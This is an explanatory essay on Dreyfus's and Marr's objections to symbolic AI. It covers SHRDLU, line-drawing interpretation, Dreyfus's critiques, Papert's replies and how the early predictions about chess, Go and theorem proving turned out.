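# Dreyfus's and Marr's objections to symbolic AI and toy domains

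## What were micro-worlds, and why did AI researchers build them?

Symbolic AI, the main line of artificial intelligence research from the 1950s into the 1980s, builds intelligence from explicit symbols that stand for things and rules for manipulating them. Around 1970, its most admired programs worked in micro-worlds, small artificial domains, such as toy blocks on a table, in which the programmer had specified everything relevant in advance.

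Two of the best-known critics of this work came from other fields. Hubert Dreyfus was an American philosopher, at MIT until 1968 and then at Berkeley, who criticized the field's claims in print from 1965 on. He held that understanding rests on a background of bodily skills and practices that nobody can write down as facts and rules. David Marr was a British neuroscientist who joined MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in the 1970s and died in 1980, at 35, before his book *Vision* was published. He held that a working program explains nothing unless one can say what problem it solves and why its method must succeed in the real world. The programs did work within their limits, but both critics disagreed with the programs' builders about what that success showed.

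Symbolic AI is based on the idea that minds and computers do the same kind of thing. A computer stores symbols and changes them according to rules. If a programmer arranges the symbols to describe a situation, changing them can correspond to reasoning about it. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who ran the MIT laboratory, claimed in *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* (1972) that all thinking, including human thinking, consists of building symbolic descriptions and operating on them. One of their favorite examples was a program Thomas Evans wrote in 1964 to solve IQ-test puzzles that ask which of several figures is to C as B is to A. The program describes figure A, changes the description until it fits B, records the changes, applies them to the description of C, and picks the answer that best fits the result. It did about as well as fifteen-year-olds on standard tests.

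Minsky and Papert had weaker evidence for the part of the thesis about humans. When they asked a five-year-old to draw a cube, he drew five faces, a square with the others around it, and rejected the usual slanted drawing, saying that cubes aren't slanted. They took this as a sign that the boy was working from a stored list of properties (square faces, right angles) and not from a picture in his head. This evidence is suggestive at most, and they granted that the success of Evans's program proved nothing, strictly speaking, about human intelligence. In 1976, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of Carnegie Mellon University made the boldest version of the claim, that a physical system that manipulates symbols has what it needs for intelligence and that anything intelligent will turn out to be such a system.

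If that is right, researchers still have to find the descriptions and the procedures, and they need somewhere to start. By 1970, puzzles and games no longer looked like a good place. In *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, Minsky and Papert (1970) told their military sponsor that AI techniques did well by human standards on "toy" problems cut off from the rest of reality. But on tasks that required some understanding of space, time or people's desires, they wrote, programs could hardly match a small child.

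Machine translation had run into the same problem at greater expense. In *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, Winograd (1971) recalls that a committee of the National Academy of Sciences judged the government's translation projects a failure in 1966, and he attributes the failure to the computer's lack of knowledge about the subject matter. In one of his examples, now famous, city councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration either "because they feared violence" or "because they advocated revolution". In the first case "they" refers to the councilmen, and in the second to the women. A translator into French has to choose between a masculine and a feminine pronoun, which requires some knowledge of councilmen because grammar doesn't settle the choice.

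This left Terry Winograd, then a doctoral student at MIT, with a dilemma, which he describes in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (1973). Nobody can separate a person's use of language from the rest of what the person knows, but it was "clearly folly" to think of giving a program all that knowledge. He therefore picked "a tiny bit of the world" and gave the program deep knowledge of it.

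### How SHRDLU handled a sentence

The resulting program, SHRDLU, controlled a simulated arm that moved blocks and pyramids around a table, all shown on a display screen. The operator typed in English, and the program typed a reply after 10 or 15 seconds on average. Winograd finished it in 1970 and published accounts of it over the next three years.

SHRDLU has three main parts: a parser with a large grammar of English, a set of semantic routines that turn phrases into descriptions of objects and actions, and a deductive system that draws conclusions and makes plans. All three use a store of simple facts, such as that B1 is a block, that B1 is red, and that B2 supports B3. The store contains no picture of the table. Winograd states explicitly that the model is a symbolic description, which includes only the aspects of the scene that matter for moving the objects and talking about them.

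The command "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" has two grammatical readings. Either the pyramid is already on a block and should go into the box, or the block is in the box and the pyramid should go on top of it. A parser that finished before semantic analysis began would have to pass on both readings. SHRDLU's parser calls the semantic routines while it is still parsing the sentence, and these routines can check the facts about the scene. No blue pyramid was on a block at that moment, so the program ruled out the first reading and carried out the second.

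SHRDLU finds the object that a phrase refers to in much the same way. Early in the published dialogue, the operator types "grasp the pyramid". A phrase with "the" should fit one particular object, but the scene holds three pyramids, so SHRDLU prints that it doesn't understand which one the operator means. A little later it lists the contents of the box, including a blue pyramid. When the operator then asks what "the pyramid" is resting on, the program picks the one it has just mentioned and answers correctly that the box supports it.

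SHRDLU plans backward from the goal. The dialogue opens with "pick up a big red block", and the block has a green one on top of it. SHRDLU's knowledge of how to pick things up is a small program in PLANNER, a language Carl Hewitt designed at the same laboratory. In PLANNER, a rule of the form "A implies B" can serve as advice to make A a new goal when trying to achieve B. The red block's top must be clear before the arm can pick it up, so the green block has to be moved, which requires a free space large enough to hold it. The deductive system works down this chain until it reaches steps that the arm can perform, and then the arm performs them in order.

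SHRDLU also kept part of the chain in memory, which let it answer questions about why it had done something. When the operator asked why it had picked up a green pyramid, it answered that it did so to get rid of it. Asked why it did that, it answered that it was cleaning off the red cube. After a few more such questions, it reached its top goal and answered "because you asked me to". The program could also learn new words. The operator defined a "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid and told SHRDLU to build one, which it did by using the definition as a plan.

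Winograd knew that a good dialogue can mislead. ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation of a psychiatrist, conversed by rearranging the user's words and reacting to a few keywords. Winograd thought it succeeded because it severely restricted the *kind* of understanding it attempted, whereas SHRDLU restricted only the subject matter. Within the blocks table, SHRDLU had to deal with reference, tense, ambiguity, planning and the memory of past events, as any user of language does. Much of the later argument is about whether restricting the subject matter also restricts the kind of understanding.

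The dialogue already showed some odd gaps. When the operator asked whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, SHRDLU answered that it didn't know, because the scene contained no example. When he told it to stack two pyramids, it tried and failed. SHRDLU's own procedures contained the limits of what the arm could do, but the program could not inspect them to find the answer. Minsky and Papert printed a version of the dialogue in their proposal, with warnings before and after it. They wrote that the demonstration "cleverly exhibits its virtues in a particular situation" and that SHRDLU would do worse if the operator changed the subject. Its vocabulary was very small, and the sample used most of it. The program could not discuss how the faces of a block relate to its edges.

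### The 1970 proposal

The same proposal contains the best-known defense of micro-worlds, which begins with an engineer who wants to know how a structure will behave when it vibrates. He pretends that its parts are perfectly rigid and that there is no friction, solves the equations, and finds that at a certain frequency the structure resists disturbance infinitely. This is absurd, but he concludes from it that the real structure has a resonance somewhere near that frequency. He then builds a slightly less false model, with damping, and uses it to examine that range of frequencies. Each of his models is a micro-world. Minsky and Papert wrote that it describes "a fairyland" where things are so simplified that "almost every statement about them would be literally false" of the real world. They were nevertheless putting "a large portion of our effort" into building a collection of such models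 and learning how to use them.

At MIT, "micro-world" could mean either a simplified model that a thinker reasons with, as the engineer does, or a simplified domain that a program works in, as SHRDLU did. The engineer has several models and knows roughly where each breaks down, whereas SHRDLU had only one, and nothing in the program marked its limits. Minsky and Papert called the use of such false but helpful models a central problem of the field, and they did not say they had solved it.

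In the long run, the researchers wanted a large stock of small theories covering ordinary life. Eugene Charniak, a graduate student, was studying what a machine would need in order to follow stories for young children. In the fable of the fox and the crow, the fox gets the crow to drop its meat by praising its voice and asking for a song. To work out whether the fox really thought the voice was lovely, a machine needs a "micro-theory" of flattery, and behind that the idea that people sometimes say things for purposes other than stating facts. Simplifying the English or using a stronger logic doesn't help. In another story, Janet is bargaining when she tells Bill that his ball isn't very good and offers him a lollipop for it, which a machine would miss if it took her at her word.

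Minsky and Papert then listed the concepts needed to understand even a little of Janet's story: time, space, owning, giving, begging, pretending, anger, the value of food compared with toys, and many others. They admitted that such a list seems endless at first, "But it is not endless. It is only large". They expected that new concepts would eventually become harder to find and less indispensable, and they were convinced that fewer than a million statements would orient a powerful intelligence in the real world. They thought the list could be incomplete at the start, since a machine that knew enough could learn more by reading, arguing and experimenting.

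This premise made small worlds look worth building. If common sense is a large but finite stock of separable theories, then work on any one of them is progress toward the whole. The proposal offers little evidence for the premise. Its figure of a million is not based on any count, and it describes the work as still scouting out the problems of building prototypes. The premise was a conjecture. Later in the 1970s, Minsky's "frames" and Roger Schank's "scripts" carried forward the research program based on it.

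### Line drawings of blocks

Work on vision provided something closer to a proof of the micro-world approach. The task was to recover flat-faced solids from a line drawing, such as one made by tracing the edges in a photograph of toy blocks. Adolfo Guzman's program SEE (1968) tackled the first part, working out which regions of the drawing belong to the same body. It used the corners as evidence for linking regions. Where three lines meet in an arrow shape, for instance, the regions on either side of the shaft probably belong to one body, so SEE linked them. After visiting all the corners, it merged the regions with enough links. Minsky and Papert thought its performance remarkable but wanted a better theory of why its apparently ad hoc rules worked. SEE often failed on walls and other repetitive patterns, where the blocks sit so close together that they share too many edges.

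David Huffman and Max Clowes independently supplied much of that theory in 1971. Huffman's version, which Owens (1997) summarizes in *Interpreting line drawings*, assumes that all faces are flat, that exactly three of them meet at every corner of a solid, and that a slight shift of the viewpoint would not change the drawing. Every line is then a convex edge, like the near edge of a box; a concave edge, like the crease where a box meets the table; or an occluding edge, where a face ends and hides whatever lies behind it. An occluding edge needs a further mark to show which side the body is on, so a line has four possible labels.

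Huffman then asked which combinations of labels can occur at a corner of a real solid. He imagined three planes cutting space into eight parts, filled some of the parts with solid material, and recorded what was visible at the central point from each empty part. The resulting catalogue is short. An L-shaped corner has two lines, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 ways to label it, but only 6 are legal. An arrow has three lines and 64 possible labellings, of which only 3 are legal.

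Owens works through a drawing with two arrows and two Ls. It can be drawn as a diamond with a straight line joining its top and bottom corners. The top and bottom corners are the arrows, which share the middle line as their shaft, and the left and right corners are the Ls. Each of the five lines can have one of four labels, so there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations.

The three legal arrows are these:

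- shaft concave, both outer lines convex
- shaft convex, both outer lines concave
- shaft convex, both outer lines occluding, with the body on the inside

Two planes can't meet along two different straight lines, and this fact alone is enough to rule out the impossible labelings of an L. Only two regions meet at an L, so if both of its lines were creases, convex or concave, the same two flat faces would meet along two different lines. At least one line of every L must therefore be occluding.

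If the middle line is concave, both arrows must be of the first kind, which makes all four outer lines convex. The L on the right then has two convex lines, which is impossible, so the middle line must be convex. That leaves two options for each arrow, or four combinations. The combination with concave outer lines at both arrows is also impossible, because it gives each L two concave lines.

Three of the 1,024 readings are left. If the lower lines are concave and the upper ones occluding, the drawing shows a tetrahedron (a solid with four triangular faces) standing on a table. If the upper lines are concave and the lower ones occluding, the tetrahedron is stuck to a wall. If all four outer lines are occluding, it is floating in space. A person couldn't tell which reading is right from the drawing alone. But if we also know that the solid touches nothing, so that its outline has no creases,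 only the floating reading is possible.

Owens also shows that a drawing can have a legal labelling even if the object it depicts is impossible. One can draw a pyramid with its top cut off so that the three sloping edges, if extended, would never meet in a point. Every corner of the drawing passes the test, but no such solid could exist. The catalogue covers only what can happen at individual corners, so it cannot rule out every impossible object.

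David Waltz, another doctoral student at MIT, took the method much further in *Generating Semantic Descriptions From Drawings of Scenes With Shadows* (Waltz, 1972). He added shadows and the cracks between touching blocks, which gives seven possible labels for a line. An L-shaped corner then has 49 conceivable labellings, of which 9 are legal. He also recorded how the light falls on each side of a line and whether one side is the table, and finished with 81 line labels. Searching through the combinations of so many labels seems impossible, but Waltz expected to need a search, so he first wrote a filter to reduce the number of candidates. Each corner starts with a list of all the labellings that are legal for its shape. The filter compares the lists at the two ends of every line and removes any labelling that gives the line a label not found at the other end. Each deletion may leave a labelling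 at a neighboring corner without a match, so the filter repeats until nothing changes.

Waltz writes that he was "amazed" when, in the first few scenes he tried, the filter left exactly one label on every line and the search had nothing to do. In harder scenes, a few lines still had more than one possible label, and he couldn't settle some of these by eye. The running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of lines, not exponentially. The finer labels had made the problem easier, because a more exact description of a corner rules out more possibilities for its neighbors. The program used no knowledge of particular objects, but it needed a reasonably good line drawing. If more than a few lines were missing, it could usually report only that it had found no labelling.

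Even so, Waltz's work was more than a demonstration, because he could say which scenes his method would handle and, to a fair extent, why. Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision*, credits Waltz and Alan Mackworth with essentially solving the interpretation problem for drawings of this type of solid. The MIT group cared about understanding why a program worked as well as getting it to run. Its next funding request, *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1971–1972*, reports that many centers had declined after an apparently successful experiment because "the principles behind the performance were not understood, hence the limitations unseen".

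MIT researchers studied blocks as a step toward machines that could see more complicated scenes. Patrick Winston had a program that learned descriptions of simple structures, such as an arch, from examples, and the laboratory planned to combine it with the programs that found the lines and the bodies. Minsky and Papert wanted a machine that could automatically analyze a desk top littered with books, pens and telephones. Waltz expected no particular trouble with cylinders, spheres and cones, and he believed that furniture, tools and household articles would follow once a program could enclose each object in a simpler shape and reconstruct its hidden parts. As Marr describes it, researchers hoped that once they understood the toy world of white blocks, they could generalize their solutions and use them as a basis for attacking richer scenes.

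## What did Dreyfus find wrong with the programs of the 1960s?

Dreyfus came to AI through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, a research organization in California. According to Brey (2001), RAND hired Dreyfus, a philosopher, as a consultant to evaluate Newell and Simon's research. He gave a talk there in August 1964 and wrote it up the next year as *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965). He granted that computers had solved certain kinds of problem, but denied that these successes were steps toward intelligence in general. He was writing five years before SHRDLU, so his targets were programs that played chess, proved theorems, translated Russian or recognized letters.

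Dreyfus began with four predictions Simon made in 1957. Simon said that within ten years a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. A computer would also prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Eight of the ten years had passed when Dreyfus's paper appeared.

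### Early success, then trouble

In 1956, a chess program at Los Alamos beat a weak player on a six-by-six board. The next year, Alex Bernstein's program for an IBM computer played two "passable amateur games" on a full board. In 1958, Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw announced their own program and wrote that reaching their goals would take "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs. In October 1960, a ten-year-old novice beat their program in 35 moves. Dreyfus thought the only improvement in nine years was that machines now played badly on 64 squares instead of 36.

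Problem solving had started even better. In 1957, the Logic Theorist, also by Newell, Shaw and Simon, proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. It worked by trial and error guided by heuristics, rules of thumb that often help but aren't guaranteed to work. Two years later, the team's General Problem Solver (GPS) could solve puzzles such as getting three missionaries and three cannibals safely across a river. But by the end of 1962, Newell was writing that most of the problems of organizing such programs were still unsolved. Meanwhile, the logician Hao Wang had written a program that proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes without heuristics. Wang's result was awkward for Simon, who considered heuristics the core of human problem solving.

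Machine translation was the most expensive case. Anthony Oettinger produced the first mechanical dictionary in 1954, and over the next ten years five government agencies spent about $16 million on translation research. By 1963, Oettinger himself called the outlook grim. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, another researcher in the field, attributed the early optimism to researchers having quickly solved many problems without noticing that these were the simplest ones.

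Dreyfus saw progress slow in the same way everywhere, and he mocked the habit of calling each program a first step. By that standard, he wrote, climbing a tree would count as progress toward the moon. But a slowdown alone doesn't show that the methods can't be extended. Progress would also slow if the remaining problems were merely harder, or if the machines were too small. Dreyfus needed independent evidence against the methods, and he looked for it in how people do the same tasks.

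### Three things people do

Dreyfus's best example comes from a chess player whom Newell and Simon had asked to think aloud. The player notices that one of his opponent's rooks is undefended, then works out what would happen if he pushed a pawn, the bishop retreated, and so on. Dreyfus called the second activity "counting out" and agreed that computers could do it. But counting out didn't seem to explain how the player found the rook. Newell, Shaw and Simon believed that a person considers fewer than 100 positions per move, apparently too few to check every piece and its possible defenders. Dreyfus thought that cues from all over the board affect how it looks to the player even though he attends to none of them, so that one area stands out as promising or dangerous. He called this fringe consciousness, after a phrase of William James. In the same way, the front of a familiar house looks thicker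 than a facade because we are marginally aware of the house behind it.

Simon's side could reply that the player had searched unconsciously. Dreyfus asked why, if the unconscious search was so good, it didn't continue until the best move occurred to the player. And if it was poor, what did the player gain by switching to a slow, conscious version of the same process? This argument isn't conclusive, because an unconscious process might be good at suggesting moves and bad at checking them, and then switching would make sense. But such a process would have to be more than fast counting out, which is most of what Dreyfus wanted to establish.

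The second ability is telling the essential from the accidental. Newell and Simon had compared how a person solved a logic problem with the steps GPS took, and reported five discrepancies. At one point, a rule allowed the solver to infer either half of an "and" statement. The person handled both halves together, while GPS went through a separate cycle for each. At another, the person realized he should have applied a rule to only one side of an expression, and went back to correct the earlier step. Newell and Simon wrote that nothing in the program corresponded to this.

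They also described a program that made plans by first solving a simplified version of a problem. To set it up, they had sorted the twelve permitted operations into eight "essential" and four "inessential" ones. Dreyfus replied that the sorting was the step that required insight, and that the programmers had done it themselves before the programming began. If another program did the sorting, it would need its own way to tell what was essential, and so on without end. Chess raised a similar difficulty. Newell had once suggested that a machine should occasionally, at random, consider sacrificing its queen. Dreyfus answered that it should consider the sacrifice when it was relevant. This is an early form of the relevance problem, the difficulty of finding which facts matter without first examining all of them.

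The third ability, tolerance of ambiguity, is easiest to see in language. "Stand near me" can mean "press up against me" when a parent says it to a child in a crowd, or "stand a mile away" when one scientist says it to another at Los Alamos. Each listener makes the phrase only as precise as the situation requires. Bar-Hillel's example was "The box was in the pen", in a story about a boy looking for his toy box. Readers know at once that the pen is a playpen, because they know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are.

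Dreyfus argued that a digital computer, which needs everything to be definite, would get caught in a circle when interpreting language. The meaning of each word depends on its context, and the context consists of other words, so the machine would have to settle the meaning of every word before it could settle the meaning of any. He saw the same circle in chess. Whether a piece is in "danger" depends on threats elsewhere on the board, and those threats depend on which pieces are in danger.

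Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, answered that by this reasoning nobody could solve the equations x + y = 101 and x − y = 99, since x depends on y and y depends on x. Adding the equations gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1. A program can store the exact symbol "x" before its value is known. Waltz's filter later determined the labels of a line drawing in much the same way.

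Papert was right about the circle, but his answer does not solve Bar-Hillel's problem. The two equations contain everything needed to solve them, and Waltz had a complete catalogue of legal corners, but nobody had a catalogue of the facts a reader might need to understand a sentence.

### Four areas of intelligent activity

Dreyfus thought that recognizing faces or artistic styles required all three abilities at once, while some other activities required none. He divided intelligent activity into four areas on this basis and used this division to explain AI's record so far.

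| Area | What it involves | Examples | Prospects for digital programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Associationistic | Meaning and context don't matter; people learn by repetition | Memorizing nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | Good |
| II. Non-formal | Meaning and context matter but are not explicit; people learn from examples | Riddles, translating natural language, recognizing distorted patterns | None |
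| III. Simple formal | Meanings are explicit and independent of context; people learn by rule | Tic-tac-toe, checkers, theorems in decidable mathematics | Good; the only unqualified successes |
| IV. Complex formal | Like III in principle, but too large to calculate out | Chess, Go, theorems in undecidable mathematics | Slight |

("Decidable" mathematics is the part in which a mechanical procedure can settle every question.)

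Newell, Shaw and Simon had written that they devised the Logic Theorist to learn how it is possible to prove theorems, discover scientific laws, play chess or understand English prose. Dreyfus classified these activities into three different areas. We can learn about understanding English from a technique that works in logic only if the two activities work in similar ways, and he thought they did not. Unlike logic problems, English sentences don't state all the relevant information.

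Researchers tended to assume instead that intelligence is a continuum. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited the field's standard anthology in 1963, placed existing programs at the low end and saw no reason to think that machines would never reach the human level. Dreyfus rewrote their passage as a speech by a fifteenth-century alchemist. Alchemists had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt, and for centuries they took this as evidence that they could turn lead into gold. The comparison explains his title, and it is fair within limits, because success at one task is evidence about another only if there is some reason to think the tasks are alike. This point does not depend on his division of intelligent activity into four areas.

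The border between Areas III and IV was the weakest part of the scheme. Dreyfus admitted that the difference was one of degree, but he thought that exponential growth turned it into a difference in kind. According to Papert, checkers has about 7 legal moves in a typical position and chess about 30. Looking six moves ahead means examining 7⁶, or 117,649, sequences in checkers and 30⁶, or 729 million, in chess. A machine a few thousand times faster would close that gap.

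Dreyfus also wrote that a checkers program could explore all possibilities to a depth of "as many as twenty moves". There are about 80 quadrillion sequences of that length, and checking them at a microsecond each would take about 2,500 years. As Papert noted, Dreyfus may have meant only that a program could sometimes look that far ahead, but a chess program could do that too.

Dreyfus nevertheless concluded that current difficulties suggested "the boundary is near", and that significant progress in Areas II and IV would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer, of which the human brain was the only existing prototype. He recommended that people and computers work together in the meantime. For example, a chess player who could find the interesting part of the board himself and have a machine count out the alternatives would be a formidable opponent.

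Dreyfus was less certain elsewhere in the paper. He wrote that only experiment could show how much progress faster machines and clever heuristics would bring. He also conceded that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical process, including those in the brain, though he thought this hopeless in practice.

### Papert's reply and the Mac Hack game

In a draft memo from January 1968, Papert separated three claims that Dreyfus had failed to distinguish: that there is some limit to what computers can do in principle, that the field had stagnated, and that programs were already close to the limit. Papert thought the claim about a limit in principle rested on imprecise talk about infinity. Dreyfus had argued that someone betting on a horse may need to know that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. A machine that leaves out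 such facts will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person, but Papert pointed out that so will any other intelligent person. He called Dreyfus's mistake the superhuman human fallacy, because it compares the machine with someone who never overlooks anything.

Papert also denied that the field had stagnated. Most of Dreyfus's examples came from the 1963 anthology, which described some of the earliest programs. Papert argued that newer work often produced no complete intelligent program because the field had matured, just as a contributor to aviation no longer had to build a whole airplane. In response to the claim that AI was near its limit, he complained that Dreyfus never considered the size of the machines, or what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do. Papert thought the main obstacles were shortages of money and talented people, along with gaps in theory.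 He expected an intelligent system to need a great deal of knowledge, so the failures of small, one-man projects proved little.

Dreyfus and Papert were both impolite. Dreyfus had accused Simon's group of helping to produce "intellectual smog", and Papert subtitled his critique of Dreyfus "A Budget of Fallacies". Papert did show that Dreyfus had quoted unfairly in places. For example, Dreyfus cited the mathematician Norbert Wiener as saying that chess machines could follow the textbooks into the middle game, but left out Wiener's next remark, that the machines would "commit absurdities" when they went wrong.

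In the most famous exchange, Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play a chess program in 1967. The program, Mac Hack, was written by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and it beat Dreyfus soundly. A computing newsletter printed the game beside a phrase from Dreyfus's 1965 paper, "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus objected that the phrase was a statement of fact, not a prediction. The original sentence supports him, since it describes the programs of 1965 and adds that Simon's deadline is two years away.

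Papert thought this answer left Dreyfus with an awkward choice. If Mac Hack was insignificant because it was not a world champion, then Dreyfus's talk of self-delusion concerned a goal well above ordinary human competence. If it was significant, his method for locating the boundary had failed within two years. The game itself is weaker evidence than this argument, since it shows only that the program could beat one poor player.

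Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, called himself "a rank amateur" and conceded that Mac Hack was reasonably competent. But he reported that it had lost every tournament game in the previous two years and seemed to have reached a point of saturation. He called the computer "at best a class C amateur" and this time tied its performance to the limitations of digital computers, writing that it was just what one would expect given those limitations.

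### Four assumptions

The 1972 book also updated the rest of the record. Newell and George Ernst had given up on GPS in 1967, partly because the program and its data filled the computer's memory. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books agreed that small early successes had led to overconfidence. Dreyfus wanted to know why researchers remained confident despite the failures. In 1965 he had blamed a single assumption, that all thinking consists of simple, definite operations, which he now divided into four.

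The biological assumption is that the brain, at some level, works by discrete operations like a computer's on/off switches. Dreyfus thought neurophysiology had already settled this empirical question against the computer model. A neuron either fires or doesn't, but if what matters is the *rate* of firing, the brain handles a continuous quantity and is in that respect analog.

According to the psychological assumption, the mind operates on bits of information by following formal rules. Many psychologists had come to accept this, so Dreyfus conceded that Simon's prediction about psychology had partly come true. But he objected that a rule can describe a process without the process following the rule. Planets, for example, don't solve the differential equations that astronomers use to calculate their orbits.

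The other two assumptions concern knowledge and the world. The epistemological assumption is that people can express everything they understand in terms of logical relations. The ontological assumption is that everything relevant to intelligent behavior can be broken down into facts that are independent of one another and of any situation.

An engineer does not need the first two assumptions, because a machine might succeed by methods quite unlike ours. Papert had made this point when he called introspection irrelevant to engineering. The assumptions about knowledge and the world matter more for a program built from explicit facts and rules, because such a program can use only what its builders have stated. These assumptions cause no trouble in chess, where the rules, the positions of the pieces and a few facts about earlier moves are all there is to know about a game.

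### How the predictions turned out

In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Simon's prediction had come true thirty years late. The machine could examine about 200 million positions a second, so the 729 million sequences in Papert's example would have taken it less than four seconds. Simon had hoped to win by discovering the heuristics of human masters rather than by brute force. Dreyfus had noted in 1965 that programs without heuristics did at least as well as programs with them wherever the two had been compared. But he was wrong to expect that brute force would not get much further in chess.

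Programs did not reach the top level in Go, which has far more legal moves than chess, until March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. AlphaGo used neural networks trained on human games and on games against itself. One network picked out promising moves, another evaluated positions, and a search worked through the consequences. This is close to the division between zeroing in and counting out, and Papert had pointed out in a footnote that chess programs already had a rough version of it, a routine that selected plausible moves. People have since found unusual positions that defeat strong Go programs, but these give little support to the claim that the boundary was near in 1965.

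Progress in mathematics was slower at first. One of the more celebrated early results credited to a computer was a proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. The proof compares a triangle ABC, in which AB equals AC, with the same triangle read as ACB. The two sides match, and so does the angle between them, so the triangles are congruent and angle B equals angle C. W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, hailed this as a computer's discovery. Dreyfus pointed out that Pappus had the proof around the year 300. According to Papert, no program had found it. Researchers produced it at a 1956 meeting while trying out, by hand, a set of rules proposed by Minsky.

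Simon's prediction about theorems arguably came true in 1996, when a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s.

Later systems have also improved on methods that mathematicians had used for decades. In 2025, AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system built on language models, found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. People chose the problem, supplied a starting program and wrote the test that scored each attempt, but the system generated the changes that led to the new method.

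The programs of 1965 were therefore not near a limit in Area IV, and going beyond them did not require a non-digital computer. Dreyfus mistakenly treated a digital computer and a program of explicit rules as nearly the same thing. AlphaGo ran on digital chips, but no programmer had written down what makes a Go move promising. Dreyfus came close to this distinction in 1972, when he remarked that a digital computer could simulate a network of randomly connected neurons and that the result would not be a heuristic program in Simon's sense. He used the point only to argue that a digital brain would not support Simon and Minsky's approach.

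Deep Blue's victory does not undermine Dreyfus's account of human chess players. The program examined millions of positions for every one that a person considers, so we learn little from it about how a person notices an undefended rook. Chess, Go and mathematical proof also have explicit rules that determine which moves or steps are legal and whether the result is a win or a valid proof, whereas no such rules determine how near is near enough when a parent tells a child to stand close. Dreyfus made this difference central to his classification. Winning at chess gave Deep Blue no ability to translate a sentence, as Dreyfus's warning about inferences from one area to another would suggest. Language models, which do converse and translate, are a much more direct test of his claims about Area II.

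## Why did Dreyfus deny that micro-worlds could grow into a world?

In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that digital programs had no prospect of handling ordinary language. Five years later SHRDLU was conversing in English, which seemed to answer him. He replied in 1979, in an essay for the second edition of *What Computers Can't Do*. The philosopher John Haugeland reprinted the essay in a well-known collection as *From micro-worlds to knowledge representation* (1981). Dreyfus did not dispute that SHRDLU worked, but he objected to the plan to enlarge such programs and join them together until they covered everyday life.

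MIT's next funding request shows how seriously the laboratory took this plan. In *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973*, Minsky and Papert (1973) promised a machine with eyes and hands that would obey an order to check a circuit board for a defective diode, "probably the third in the row on the left", and replace it if necessary. The machine would know nothing about the board in advance. To build it, the laboratory would extend SHRDLU and the vision programs from blocks to electronics. They wrote that they would be surprised if this or any other milestone took as much as three years. They believed that intelligence had fewer subsystems than an Apollo mission, and that their laboratory had already considered a significant fraction of them. One researcher, R. Woodham, proposed a robot that would pour coffee on request and stir in the cream and sugar, starting with polyhedral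 cups.

By 1974 Winograd had stopped work on SHRDLU and begun a new system on different principles. No robot of the 1970s could have followed the order about the diode.

### Owning a pyramid

In SHRDLU's published dialogue, the operator says that the blue pyramid is his, and SHRDLU replies that it understands. He adds that he owns blocks that are not red, but nothing that supports a pyramid. When he asks whether he owns the box, SHRDLU correctly answers no, because the box supports the blue pyramid. This exchange may make it seem that SHRDLU has a small theory of owning, to which a programmer could later add buying, lending and theft.

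Dreyfus took his answer from Herbert Simon. In *Artificial Intelligence Systems That Understand*, Simon (1977) remarked that AI researchers used words like "understanding" more freely than experimental psychologists did, and he examined what the word meant in SHRDLU's case. To find out whether someone owns an object, SHRDLU checks whether the object has the tag "owned". The operator's second remark gives it a rule for assigning the tag, but the rule mentions only colors, shapes and support. SHRDLU can therefore say who owns what without understanding what ownership is. Simon wrote that a better program might remember how it got the box, or look for a receipt. It would react differently to a request to move somebody else's box. In general, it would carry out the tests and actions that law and custom connect with ownership.

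Dreyfus accepted the diagnosis but didn't think that adding the missing tests would solve the problem. A receipt is evidence of ownership only to someone who knows about paying, and moving a neighbor's box may be theft or a favor. He also thought that a program that passed all of Simon's tests would still not understand owning unless it realized that it couldn't own anything itself. In his view, a program can't own things, just as a table can't, because it doesn't belong to the community whose practices make owning possible. This last point is weaker than the rest, because a programmer could tell the program that it can't own things, and people understand many institutions that they can't take part in, as a ten-year-old can understand voting.

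Haugeland made the same case in 1985 with a joke, reprinted in the blog post *John Haugeland on the failure of micro-worlds* (The Universe of Discourse, 2026). An operator offers SHRDLU a squirt gun for a big red block, but "trade" isn't in SHRDLU's vocabulary. The operator defines a trade as a free exchange of property, but SHRDLU doesn't have the word "free" either. His definition of "free" relies on "act", and his definition of "act" relies on "people", which are also missing. The real SHRDLU learned "steeple" easily because the definition mentions only cubes and pyramids, which it already had. Defining "trade" requires concepts from outside the blocks world.

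### A world and a set of facts

Dreyfus thought the term "micro-world" was misleading, because a set of facts about blocks is only a domain, however neatly the facts fit together. He used "world" to mean an organized whole of objects, purposes, skills and practices that gives people's activities their sense, an idea he took from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. A child's blocks belong to a world that also includes knocking down towers and competing with brothers for the best pieces. SHRDLU's table isn't a small part of that world, because nobody plays with the blocks on it.

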